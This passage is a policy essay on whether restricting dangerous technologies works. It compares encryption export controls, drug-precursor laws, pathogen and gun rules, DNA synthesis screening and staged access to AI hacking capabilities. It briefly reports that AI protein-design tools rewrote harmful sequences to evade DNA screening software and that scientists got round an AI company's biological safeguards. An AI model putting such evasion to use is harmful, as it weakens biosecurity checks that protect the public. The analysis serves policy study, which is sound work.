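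Horowitz and Kahn, like Kapoor and Narayanan, argue that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Even so, there are reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's advanced chips into China, and Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to learn to make their own. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Horowitz and Kahn describe nuclear nonproliferation as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others can't get elsewhere. This is their best argument, and the falling cost of AI and the release of open-weight models both strengthen it.

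Finally, they point out that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even an old bomb changes how other countries treat it, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually as models improve. This describes competition between states well, but it matters less for misuse. There, AI does resemble nuclear weapons, because an old model that is good enough for the attack is as dangerous as a new one.

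Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can buy time, but for governing AI in the long run they prefer standards bodies and regulators such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. Such regulation can be strict. The FDA keeps a new drug off the market until the manufacturer has shown that it is safe and effective.

Biology also differs from nuclear technology in that microbes multiply. A stolen sample too small for anyone to miss could supply a whole weapons programme, whereas every nuclear bomb needs its own uranium.

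### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits long. The government wanted American intelligence agencies to be able to keep reading foreign messages. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, few enough for computers to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 128-bit key would take about 3 × 10^26 times as long.

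US export controls on strong encryption could not rely on a physical bottleneck. In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for strong encryption, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case. The export rules did not cover printed books, so supporters published the program's code on paper, and people overseas scanned it into computers. Foreign companies also sold strong encryption, using mathematics that academics had been publishing since the 1970s.

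US export restrictions on encryption harmed honest users and American companies. In 1995, when people were starting to send credit card numbers over the internet, a French researcher broke a 40-bit export-strength key in eight days, mostly with idle computers. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals. One federal appeals court also held that the code of an encryption program was protected speech, although it later agreed to rehear the case. The government abandoned most of the restrictions in January 2000, but many browsers and websites continued to support the old export-strength keys, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick them into using those keys.

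Export controls on encryption kept it weak in many ordinary products sold abroad for years, which probably helped agencies that wanted to read large amounts of ordinary traffic. However, anyone who cared enough could get strong encryption by using PGP. A restriction that affects most people but misses the most determined can give an intelligence agency some help, but it does very little to prevent catastrophic misuse.

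The research organisation RAND has compared the governance of AI with that of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and one of its themes is the difference between controlling physical and non-physical assets. A trained AI model is as easy to copy as the encryption program PGP, but a frontier model is much harder to create, so a government has a chance to act before the first copy gets out. Encryption also mainly protects its users, and restricting it left them more exposed to criminals, whereas a model that finds software flaws is dual-use, so restricting it less clearly harms security.

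### Methamphetamine ingredients

In the 1990s most American methamphetamine producers relied on ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold medicines. Small laboratories can make the drug, but making those ingredients requires a large and complex industrial process. In May 1995 the Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the ingredients that producers used nationwide.

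Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, compared prices, hospital records and arrests before and after the closures. The change was sudden and they knew its cause, so they could distinguish its effects from gradual trends in drug use, which is difficult with most drug laws. The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Hospital admissions for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change, so a general decline in drug use is an unlikely explanation.

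The price returned to normal within four months, and most of the other measures were nearly back to normal within eighteen. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially at any point. The temporary effect was still useful. If hospital admissions halved at once and then rose steadily back to normal over eighteen months, the closures prevented as many admissions as would normally occur in four and a half months.

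Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, describe how methamphetamine producers recovered from each restriction by switching to whatever was still unregulated. A 1988 law covered ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in bulk powder but not in tablets. A 1993 law restricted ephedrine tablets. Laws in 1996 and 2000 tightened the limits on other medicines but exempted blister packs.

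Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted retail sales of the medicines themselves. Customers could buy only limited amounts, and in most states they had to show identification. The states acted at different times, so Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that already had a law with states that did not. They estimate that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. They count this as a success in itself, because the laboratories produce toxic waste. But they found no evidence that the drug became more expensive or that people used less of it. Imports from Mexico increased at about the same time and probably replaced the lost production. A country that restricts its own AI companies has a similar problem if its citizens can download an equally capable foreign model.

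Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 measures against drug ingredients and judged 14 of the measures effective. The success rate depended on where in the supply chain a measure applied:

| Type of measure | Number studied | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a company that supplied drug producers | 2 | 2 |
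| Rules for wholesalers | 10 | 5 |
| Rules for shops and pharmacies | 25 | 7 |

The failures mostly happened because the rule covered a chemical that producers weren't using, because it affected only small producers, or because producers found another supplier. One study in the review estimates that American controls more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine domestically, but that switching to Mexican imports removed 62% to 83% of the effect on prices.

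Dobkin and Nicosia doubted that anyone could easily repeat the 1995 success with cocaine or heroin, whose ingredients came from less concentrated sources. In *It's hard to change a market*, Shostack quotes their conclusion as evidence that the war on drugs is futile. The later review suggests that they were too pessimistic. A 1989 American law affected the heroin market for two to five years. In 2006, the United States regulated a chemical used to make cocaine. The price of cocaine then doubled, and the share of people who had used it in the past month fell by 29%. These effects had barely faded when the studies ended five to eight years later. Giommoni and colleagues think results this remarkable need confirmation, partly because other countries import cocaine from the same region and should have seen a similar drop. One research team also produced most of the evidence.

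Nothing comparable happened with methamphetamine in the long run. Caulkins (2025), in *Comment to the United States Sentencing Commission*, reports that almost all methamphetamine sold in the United States is now highly pure. In a sample of federal cases, average purity was 91% even among street dealers. A gram costs about $46, half the price of cocaine. But American production has nearly disappeared, and authorities seized only 34 laboratories in 2024.

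Controls on ingredients might work for longer against a terrorist than against a drug market. Drug producers have thousands of paying customers, which gives them a reason to find new suppliers, whereas a lone attacker has no customers and may give up when a supplier turns him away. But he also needs much less. If he needs to buy an ingredient for a biological weapon only once, halving its supply may achieve nothing, whereas halving the supply of a drug prevents a good deal of harm.

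### Dangerous pathogens

After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress restricted both pathogens and the people who work with them. According to *USA Patriot Act*, a page from the US National Institutes of Health, the new law made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that peaceful purposes do not reasonably justify. It also barred "restricted persons", such as people with serious criminal convictions, from having any of the pathogens on an official list. A second law, in 2002, required laboratories to register those pathogens and to have the government vet their staff.

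Some scientists feared that the laws would drive researchers away. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared papers about anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws. It found that, after the laws, researchers published more papers each year, newcomers entered the field faster, and more organisations took part.

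Research did become less efficient. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* reports a two- to fivefold increase in cost, measured in papers published per million dollars. The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* gives a slightly larger change for anthrax, from an average of 17 papers per million dollars before 2002 to three afterwards.

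These figures probably exaggerate how much the rules hindered research, because Congress also greatly increased spending on biodefence after the letters. If funding rises tenfold and the number of papers doubles, papers per dollar fall by 80% even if the rules had no effect on research. Some of the money went to secure laboratories that took years to build. Some went to vaccines and drugs, and paper counts do not measure their value.

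Nobody has a comparable measurement of the benefit. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters kept working at his Army laboratory for years under the new rules. The growth of the field may also have cancelled some of the benefit. If vetting halves the chance that any one researcher is dangerous but the number of researchers doubles, the expected number of dangerous researchers stays the same.

An AI company that gives a powerful biological model only to vetted scientists is doing something similar, probably at a lower potential cost because it does not need to build secure laboratories. But regulators of pathogens could begin with a fairly small number of known institutions, and there is no list of the people running AI models on their own computers. The pathogen rules also have gaps. Anthrax occurs naturally in soil, and a list of known organisms does not include new ones. As laboratories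 get better at building viruses from synthetic DNA, locking up existing samples will protect less.

### Guns and gun buyers

American gun laws allow the closest comparison between restricting a tool and screening the people who want it. Bans on assault weapons (mostly semi-automatic rifles with military features) and on magazines that hold many rounds apply to nearly everyone. Background checks stop only buyers with a disqualifying record.

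In January 2026 RAND (2026) published the final edition of its review of this research, which covers 207 studies and 18 types of policy. Its ratings range from "inconclusive" through "limited" and "moderate" to "supportive", the strongest. NRA-ILA's *Virginia Legislature Moves Semi-Auto and Magazine Ban* (2026) quotes the findings on bans, and Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, summarises those on screening:

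| Policy | Evidence on homicides | Evidence on mass shootings |
|---|---|---|
| Assault weapon bans | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| High-capacity magazine bans | Inconclusive | Limited evidence of a reduction |
| Background checks by licensed dealers | Moderate evidence of fewer firearm homicides | None reported in the summary |
| Background checks on private sales | Moderate evidence of fewer homicides | None reported in the summary |
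| Permits to buy a gun | Limited evidence of a reduction | Limited evidence of a reduction |

There is also moderate evidence that banning gun possession by people under domestic violence restraining orders reduces killings of partners. The evidence is stronger where the law requires them to hand over guns they already own.

Screening therefore has better evidence behind it than bans do, at least for ordinary homicide. An "inconclusive" rating means that researchers can't tell what effect a policy has, though NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, treats the review as confirmation that bans are ineffective. The ratings also change as evidence accumulates. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023), which covers an earlier edition of the review, describes raising the ratings for magazine bans and for stricter background checks.

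Assault weapon bans also had little chance of affecting total homicides. Over five years, according to NRA-ILA, the FBI listed more than three times as many people killed with knives as with rifles of any kind. The federal ban of 1994 to 2004 left existing guns in circulation. Manufacturers then altered the banned models just enough to sell them legally again, as RAND's Andrew Morral explains in CBS News' *What happens if assault-style weapons and high-capacity magazines are banned?*. The ban is therefore weak evidence about what a restriction without these gaps would do.

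Mass shootings are the better test of the assault weapons ban, which was partly meant to prevent them. Lundberg et al. (2024) found that the ban was associated with fewer public mass shootings and fewer deaths in them. A study described by CBS News estimates that it prevented 11 such shootings. Morral is cautious about crediting the ban because handgun murders, rapes and other violent crimes also fell during those years, and the ban can hardly explain that.

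Small numbers make the question even harder to answer. A country that averages three such shootings a year would have about 30 in a decade, but chance alone would often move the total up or down by five or six. A law that prevented a fifth of them would lower the expected total by six, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

Background checks resemble the checks an AI company might make before giving someone access to a dangerous ability. Both depend on a seller who can refuse. According to Napoletano, RAND stresses that background checks do less good when people can easily avoid them. An open-weight model lets people avoid the AI company's checks altogether. Background checks also rely on what a buyer has already done. Many ordinary killers have a criminal record, but someone planning a single enormous crime may not.

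### Attacks that did not happen

A restriction that prevents an attack leaves little evidence that it did. If a man gives up on a biological weapon because he can't get the pathogen, he is unlikely to mention it, and no database records the people he would have killed. Failures of restriction make the news. This makes restrictions look less effective than they are, but a useless restriction can also look successful if no attacks happen for a long time.

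If deadly anthrax attacks would happen in the United States about once every 30 years without the pathogen rules, there would still be a 44% chance of none in the 24 years since 2002. The absence of such an attack is therefore only weak evidence that the rules work.

For rarer events, we can learn almost nothing from the record about whether a restriction worked. If a new rule halved Righetti's 0.15% annual risk of a deadly epidemic, the chance of thirty years without one would rise from 95.6% to 97.8%. Someone who initially gave the rule a 50% chance of working should raise that to only about 50.6% after thirty years without an epidemic.

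A rule with no measurable effect may still have been useful. In 2005 the United States regulated mixtures containing a chemical used to make heroin, but heroin's price, purity and supply did not change. Producers had been using the pure chemical, not mixtures. Giommoni and colleagues count the rule among the failures, but suggest that it may have stopped producers from switching to mixtures when the pure chemical became scarce. That is possible, but almost any useless rule could be defended in the same way.

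Researchers can instead measure earlier steps that happen often enough to count, such as how many suspicious orders suppliers refuse or whether testers posing as criminals can buy a forbidden item. But these measures can mislead. After the cold medicine laws, the number of methamphetamine laboratories fell by 36%, while people went on taking as much of the drug as before. A measure of progress has to include substitutes, which for AI means testing what an attacker could do with every available model, not only the restricted one.

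The choice of cases can also mislead, because governments are more likely to attempt and keep strict restrictions when a technology is easy to control and has few other uses. Nuclear weapons needed a scarce material and had very few makers and no civilian customers. We can't infer from their limited spread under those conditions what the same treaty would have achieved for something people could make at home.

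It is also unclear how far lessons from drugs and ordinary gun crime apply to mass killing. The criminologist James Alan Fox, whom NRA-ILA quotes, describes mass killers as "determined, deliberate and dead-set on murder" and thinks they will find the means regardless of the law. If he is right, restrictions that work on impulsive or half-hearted criminals would fail against mass killers, who are the main concern here.

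But determination helps attackers only if they can get a suitable weapon. An American who can't buy one rifle can usually buy another gun that will kill nearly as many people. Aum Shinrikyo, despite its money and determination, had to fall back on sarin, which killed far fewer people than an epidemic could have. When the best substitute is much less deadly, a restriction can save many lives even if it doesn't stop anyone from attempting an attack.

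## Can control of materials and services stop an attack?

An attacker who has a capable AI model on his own computer and has escaped the notice of the police still needs materials, equipment or laboratory services to start an epidemic, and he usually has to buy them. The argument for controlling these chokepoints is that a seller can refuse a customer, whereas nobody can take back a model or a scientific paper after publication.

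In early 2024 the newsletter Hyperdimensional argued against regulating AI models to prevent biological attacks. Its reasons were that attackers would ignore the rules and that enforcing them on everyone would take something like China's internet censorship. Laboratory equipment, by contrast, is physical and specialised, so governments can regulate it without limiting what people may read or write. The newsletter also doubted that chatbots could help an untrained attacker much, though that is less certain now. The case for controlling materials and services doesn't depend on that doubt, because those controls matter more if AI spreads skill more widely.

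Controls work much better on some inputs than on others. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, worked with research partners to compare more than 200 points at which someone could interfere with a biological attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), which the staff wrote for the American think tank IFP, reports that none was as promising as synthetic DNA, which companies make to order from a sequence the customer sends. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA, and only about 200 companies in the world make it in gene-length pieces. A DNA order also reveals far more about the customer's purpose than an order for pipettes does. Sentinel Bio funds DNA screening, so its staff have a stake in this ranking, but the contrast with pipettes is hard to dispute.

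Unlike the controls on methamphetamine ingredients, DNA screening does not reduce the overall supply. It turns away only a few buyers, too few to attract a new supplier.

### What a supplier checks

*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes the two parts of screening. The supplier first compares the ordered sequence with databases of sequences from dangerous pathogens. If it finds a match, it checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the sequence. Many customers do, since research on vaccines and diagnostic tests often requires parts of dangerous organisms.

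Checking only people who have ordered something dangerous avoids most of the base-rate problem. But it doesn't help with trusted insiders such as the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters, who could have explained the order convincingly to any supplier. Customer checks work best against people with no credentials. In Righetti's scenario of improved AI, such people account for much more of the risk than they do today.

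Checking sequences costs very little, and free software can do it. Checking customers used to be expensive because an employee had to look up publications, employers and sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. The AI-assisted checks were at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so the human check would add 7% to 20% to the cost of a new customer's first order, and the AI-assisted check would add less than 2%.

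Even a small cost can matter when screening is voluntary. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays orders and sometimes means turning away revenue, while a competitor that skips it may win the business. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so a supplier may also see no benefit in paying for screening. Many DNA companies therefore want the government to regulate them.

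Screening looks worthwhile for society as a whole. IFP cites British research estimating that mandatory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, by preventing pandemics. But IFP's claim that the benefits "vastly outweigh" the costs is too strong. If an attack were a quarter as likely as the researchers assumed, and the benefits fell in proportion, screening would return only about 88p for every £1.

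### How many suppliers have to screen?

Gammack warns that one supplier's failure can undermine everyone else's work. IFP disagrees and cites LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let police track stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had the transmitter, and car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had it. Similarly, an attacker who doesn't know which suppliers screen would risk an investigation with any order.

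The LoJack comparison is weaker than it looks because car thieves steal repeatedly, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. Someone who steals 50 cars a year has a 64% chance of taking at least one with a transmitter, even if only 2% of cars have them. IFP's own model of DNA screening supports this objection more than it supports the LoJack example. In that model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% of suppliers achieves almost nothing, and the benefit grows quickly only above 50% or 60%.

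A simplified version shows why. Suppose a share c of suppliers screen, screening catches a dangerous order with probability e, and a buyer whom a supplier catches gives up or gets arrested with probability r. Otherwise he tries another supplier at random. His chance of eventually getting what he wants is:

(1 − ce) / (1 − ce(1 − r))

If screening catches 90% of dangerous orders, the results are:

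| Suppliers that screen | Buyer's success if half of refusals stop him | Buyer's success if a tenth of refusals stop him |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 71% | 92% |
| 80% | 44% | 80% |
| 100% | 18% | 53% |

Reporting refused orders to the police matters about as much as how many suppliers screen. If suppliers refuse orders but never report them, a persistent buyer can keep trying. Screening therefore depends on actor targeting, and also improves it, because a reported refusal gives the police a name and a reason to investigate. The figures in the table also depend on the buyer not knowing which suppliers screen. If he knew of one that didn't, he would succeed every time at any coverage below 100%, and Gammack would be right.

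By 2030, IFP wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests. These targets roughly match the third row of the table, where screening would stop 56% of would-be attackers if half of refusals stopped the buyer. In a rough check, Righetti assumed that obstacles to buying DNA stop 30% of people skilled enough to make a virus. Raising that to 56% would cut successful attacks by 37%. But, as with policing, 56% is far short of the 94% needed to cancel an elevenfold rise in the number of skilled people.

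### The American rules of November 2026

For years, American suppliers screened DNA orders voluntarily. A 2024 framework directed federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened, but it let suppliers certify their own screening. On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced it with a stricter policy, fifteen months after the deadline in a presidential order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a non-profit that campaigns for such rules. Its *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains what changes when the policy takes full effect in October 2027.

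Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to:

- screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report suspicious orders that it can't resolve;
- keep records for at least eight years.

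The operators of the screening software will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. NIST will test suppliers by posing as a dangerous customer. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

The rules' main gap is that they bind people who take federal research money, and a lone attacker probably doesn't. They will affect him only if his supplier also serves federally funded researchers and decides to screen all its customers. NTI points out that nothing requires suppliers to do this, and that those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Certification may also reduce uncertainty about who screens, because researchers have to know which suppliers qualify. A law covering every supplier would avoid that problem.

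Biosecurity specialists gave the policy qualified praise in comments to the journal *Science*, which 王 (2026) summarises in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get enough money for the work it must do quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the policy will make misuse harder, but he finds some of its central terms vague and thinks a determined buyer could still get round it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that people can alter pathogens without making their DNA from scratch. She regards screening as necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospitals.

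A future president could also revise the policy, because it is not a law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the United States has no single biosecurity law, and the only enforceable legal penalties come from the programme for listed pathogens that Congress strengthened after the anthrax letters. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January that would require all gene synthesis companies to screen, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). The House has its own version, and NTI wants Congress to merge the two early in 2027.

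Mandatory screening of DNA synthesis orders has unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting it in June 2026, along with Nobel laureates and DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers' support is better evidence that the burden is tolerable, because they would bear it, while AI companies have an obvious reason to favour rules that apply to others.

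### How well does screening work?

In 2006 someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the order properly (Hopkins 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). Nearly twenty years later, IFP's writers had a short fragment of the Ebola genome sent to a shared office, and nobody asked them any questions. Both orders should have prompted a check, even though a fragment is not a virus.

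A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening, but other specialists disputed its methods. IFP's writers say several unpublished studies, one of which they worked on, support the general conclusion, and that some suppliers that claimed to screen did it badly. The researchers kept those results private to avoid helping attackers. That is sensible, but it leaves outsiders having to trust people who campaign for stricter screening. NIST's tests should provide more independent evidence.

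AI can also make screening less effective. Most screening software looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences, but AI can design proteins that do the same job as a natural one with a quite different sequence. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that design tools from around 2023 could rewrite harmful proteins so that screening software missed them. The software's makers have since fixed this weakness. IFP reports that when researchers made a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way, the proteins did not reliably keep their function. A design that gets past the software may therefore not work as a weapon, although tests of a few proteins are thin evidence for such an important claim.

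In September 2025 scientists published the first working whole genomes written by AI, for viruses that infect bacteria. *ADAPT*, a proposal for better detection of AI-designed pathogens, notes that existing software could recognise them because they closely resembled natural viruses, but that current screening was not designed with AI-written genomes in mind.

In June 2026 IFP thought evasion with AI was not yet the most pressing problem, because an attacker could more easily use a supplier that didn't screen at all. By November, Sentinel Bio was more worried. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that AI agents may have made many current screening procedures inadequate without further fixes, and that new laboratory techniques have weakened them too. They expect better software to give screeners back the advantage, for instance by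 predicting what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles. But although they have spent years promoting screening, they also say they would give it a lower priority if it stopped being robust.

Order records provide some protection against weaknesses that nobody has found yet. If a DNA supplier keeps them for eight years, investigators can check old orders with newer software, and trace the buyer if DNA from an order is used in an attack. This could deter people who fear arrest, but it would not stop a first attack by someone who doesn't.

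### Machines and borders

Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory print its own DNA instead of ordering it. Few laboratories have them today, and their capabilities are still limited, but IFP expects them to spread and to make longer sequences. If they did, the chokepoint would move from DNA suppliers to the machines' manufacturers. The new American rules require a machine to block any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gronvall objects that this covers only new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but doesn't require it.

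The number of machines without built-in controls will grow until the rule takes effect, so acting early matters. IFP argues that building controls into new machines is far easier than altering the thousands that laboratories already own. Yet it knew of nobody working full-time on securing the machines.

National laws leave a bigger gap because they don't reach suppliers in other countries. Of the companies that make gene-length DNA, about 25% are in the United States, 33% in China and 11% in the European Union. Even if all three passed laws and every company obeyed, the laws would cover only 69% of suppliers. To reach IFP's 80% target, more than a third of the suppliers elsewhere would also have to screen. Some already do so voluntarily, and Britain and New Zealand are working on mandatory rules. But *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues,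 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. That count is probably broader than IFP's count of 200, and some suppliers may screen without advertising it.

Zakaria and colleagues say that many governments haven't considered the issue, and few are actively opposed. That makes agreement easier than it was for nuclear weapons. Commercial pressure may also help. Hopkins thinks suppliers abroad may adopt American standards to keep American customers, even without a treaty. IFP reports that a German supplier began using better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. This pressure works only on companies that want these customers' business.

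Some attackers could still get around even a worldwide law. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* that screening is "not an absolute barrier" and would not alone stop determined people with scientific expertise and the right tools. Sentinel Bio wants to add controls elsewhere, including on live pathogens, contract research companies and automated laboratories that run experiments for remote customers.

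### What forecasters expect from safeguards

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments, to estimate how much such measures would help. Of the experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The respondents estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and then how thirteen possible advances in AI would change that chance.

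The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. The forecasters gave similar answers.

The institute then asked about safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. The experts then supposed that governments had required two things:

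- Companies would keep frontier models closed and protect them against users who try to trick them into giving dangerous answers.
- DNA suppliers in the major economies would screen both orders and customers.

With both measures in place, the estimate fell to 0.4%. Together they removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added.

The institute's summary gives only the combined effect of screening and AI safeguards, a 68% cut in risk, so it is unclear how much each contributes. If they worked independently and equally well, each would cut the risk by about 43%. But the total would be the same if screening cut it by 60% and the safeguards by 20%, which would make control of materials the more important response, or if those figures were reversed, which would favour restricting the technology.

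The difference matters because it may be too late to close off abilities that published models already have. If screening cuts the risk by 60%, losing the AI safeguards would raise it from 0.4% to 0.5%. If the safeguards make the 60% cut instead, losing them would raise the risk to 1%. Safeguards on closed models are imperfect too. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had got round its biological safeguards. The company did not claim that they meant harm.

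Most respondents expected AI to gain the abilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. But by April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model matched a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test, and AI had probably passed another survey threshold, on long written questions about biological risk.

When Parry and colleagues surveyed a different mix of people for the institute after o3 had passed the test, the median estimate of the risk was no higher than the original 0.3%, so 1.5% should not be read as experts' current estimate. In the earlier survey, people who thought an ability was years away may have taken its early arrival as a sign that AI was advancing faster in every other way too. The later respondents put the risk at 1.3% if half of the participants in a future trial completed the core laboratory tasks, close to the 1.25% in the earlier survey. The forecasts therefore seem to depend more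 on what people can do in a laboratory than on test scores.

All these numbers are opinions about events that have never happened, and nobody has tested the experts' estimate of how well the safeguards would work. The estimate also assumes that major economies would all require screening, which they don't yet do.

### Why cyberattack has no equivalent

Christine Wormuth, who heads NTI, describes buying synthetic DNA as the point "where digital ideas become physical reality". A cyberattack needs no such physical step, because the attacker's plan, tools and the attack itself are all software, which he can copy for almost nothing and send anywhere.

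He does need a computer and an internet connection, but controlling access to them would not be a useful way to stop him. Billions of people own them, many companies sell them, and a seller can't tell from a purchase what the buyer plans to do. Even a request to attack a particular network is ambiguous, because it may come from someone hired to test that network's security. Suppliers of genetic sequences can at least identify the few customers who order sequences from a dangerous virus and check them more closely.

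In hacking, the closest equivalents are accounts with AI companies and rented computing power, but a hacker who runs an open-weight model on his own hardware needs neither. Companies that rent out computing power would also struggle to spot hackers by the size of their bills, since about $1,000 of computing can be enough to build a working attack.

Timing is another difference. A DNA supplier can hold an order for a few days while it investigates the customer, and the attacker has nothing to work with until the parcel arrives. By contrast, some of the ARTEX intrusions took only hours.

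A hacker needs a flaw in the victim's software, and the victim can repair it. The repair protects against every attacker who would have used that flaw, including those nobody has identified. But software contains many flaws, and a repair helps only if the defender makes it before an attacker gets in.

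## Can a temporary restriction give defenders enough time?

Defenders are more likely to repair software in time if they get the best tools before attackers do. An AI company can arrange this through staged access, which means giving a capability to selected defenders first and to the public later or never. The restriction only has to last until the defenders finish their repairs, so it can succeed even if the capability eventually spreads everywhere.

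### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the period before a capability becomes widely available the adaptation buffer. During this period, governments and companies know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do, so they can prepare. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best AI models into defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Many useful preparations don't involve AI.

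She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Limited restrictions can postpone the date when everyone has the capability, and better forecasting can give defenders earlier warning. Laboratory trials with novices, like Active Site's, help with forecasting.

Most of the benefit of a temporary restriction comes from what defenders do during it. Suppose a capability, once public, creates a 1% annual chance of a catastrophic attack. A six-month delay by itself avoids about half a percentage point of risk. If defenders use those six months to build something that halves the risk for the next ten years, they avoid about five more percentage points.

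For a flaw in software, the buffer is long enough if:

time to find the flaw + time to fix it + time to install the fix < time until attackers have the capability

The best open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on the company's work with defenders, reports that a serious flaw found by its Mythos Preview model takes two weeks to patch on average. Users then have to install the patch, which has for years taken them weeks to months, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. If installation takes two months, it takes about 74 days in total to write and install the patch. If defenders get a model six and a half months before attackers have a comparable one, they would therefore have to find the flaw within about four months. If they get it four months before, they would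 have only seven weeks.

The two-week average is probably too low, because Anthropic published it about six weeks after the project began and it can only include flaws patched by then.

### The balance between attack and defence

The balance between attack and defence is how much a technology helps attackers compared with how much it helps defenders. One way to judge it is to ask whether successful attacks would become more or less common if everyone had the technology. If it multiplies the number of attempts by a, and the chance that each one succeeds by s, the number of successful attacks changes by a factor of:

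a × s

Suppose an AI model triples the number of attempted intrusions, and software companies use the same model to fix enough flaws to halve each attempt's chance of success. Successful attacks rise by 50%. If the companies keep fixing flaws until the chance of success is a quarter of its original level, successful attacks fall to 25% below where they started. The model can therefore favour attackers in its first year and defenders later. A temporary restriction makes the most sense in such cases, because it postpones the extra attempts until the repairs are further along.

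Software suits this approach unusually well. A patch costs almost nothing to copy, and one patch can protect every user of a program. Finding a flaw also takes much the same skill whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. Just Security argues that this makes early access for defenders uniquely effective against cyberattacks, and that other dangers may need a different response.

Software in power grids and hospitals takes longer to repair. An operator can't restart a power station's control computers whenever a patch arrives, and has to make sure that the patch itself won't cause a blackout. Some old systems have no patches, so their owners have to replace them. Anthropic makes exceptions to its usual deadlines when a flaw affects critical infrastructure, other software that is hard to update, or the technical standards on which the internet runs.

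Defences against a pandemic take longer still. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine eleven months later, in December. That was very fast for a vaccine, but a four-month or even a seven-month buffer would still be too short, and most people waited longer for a dose. Defenders also can't develop a vaccine against a virus that nobody has made yet.

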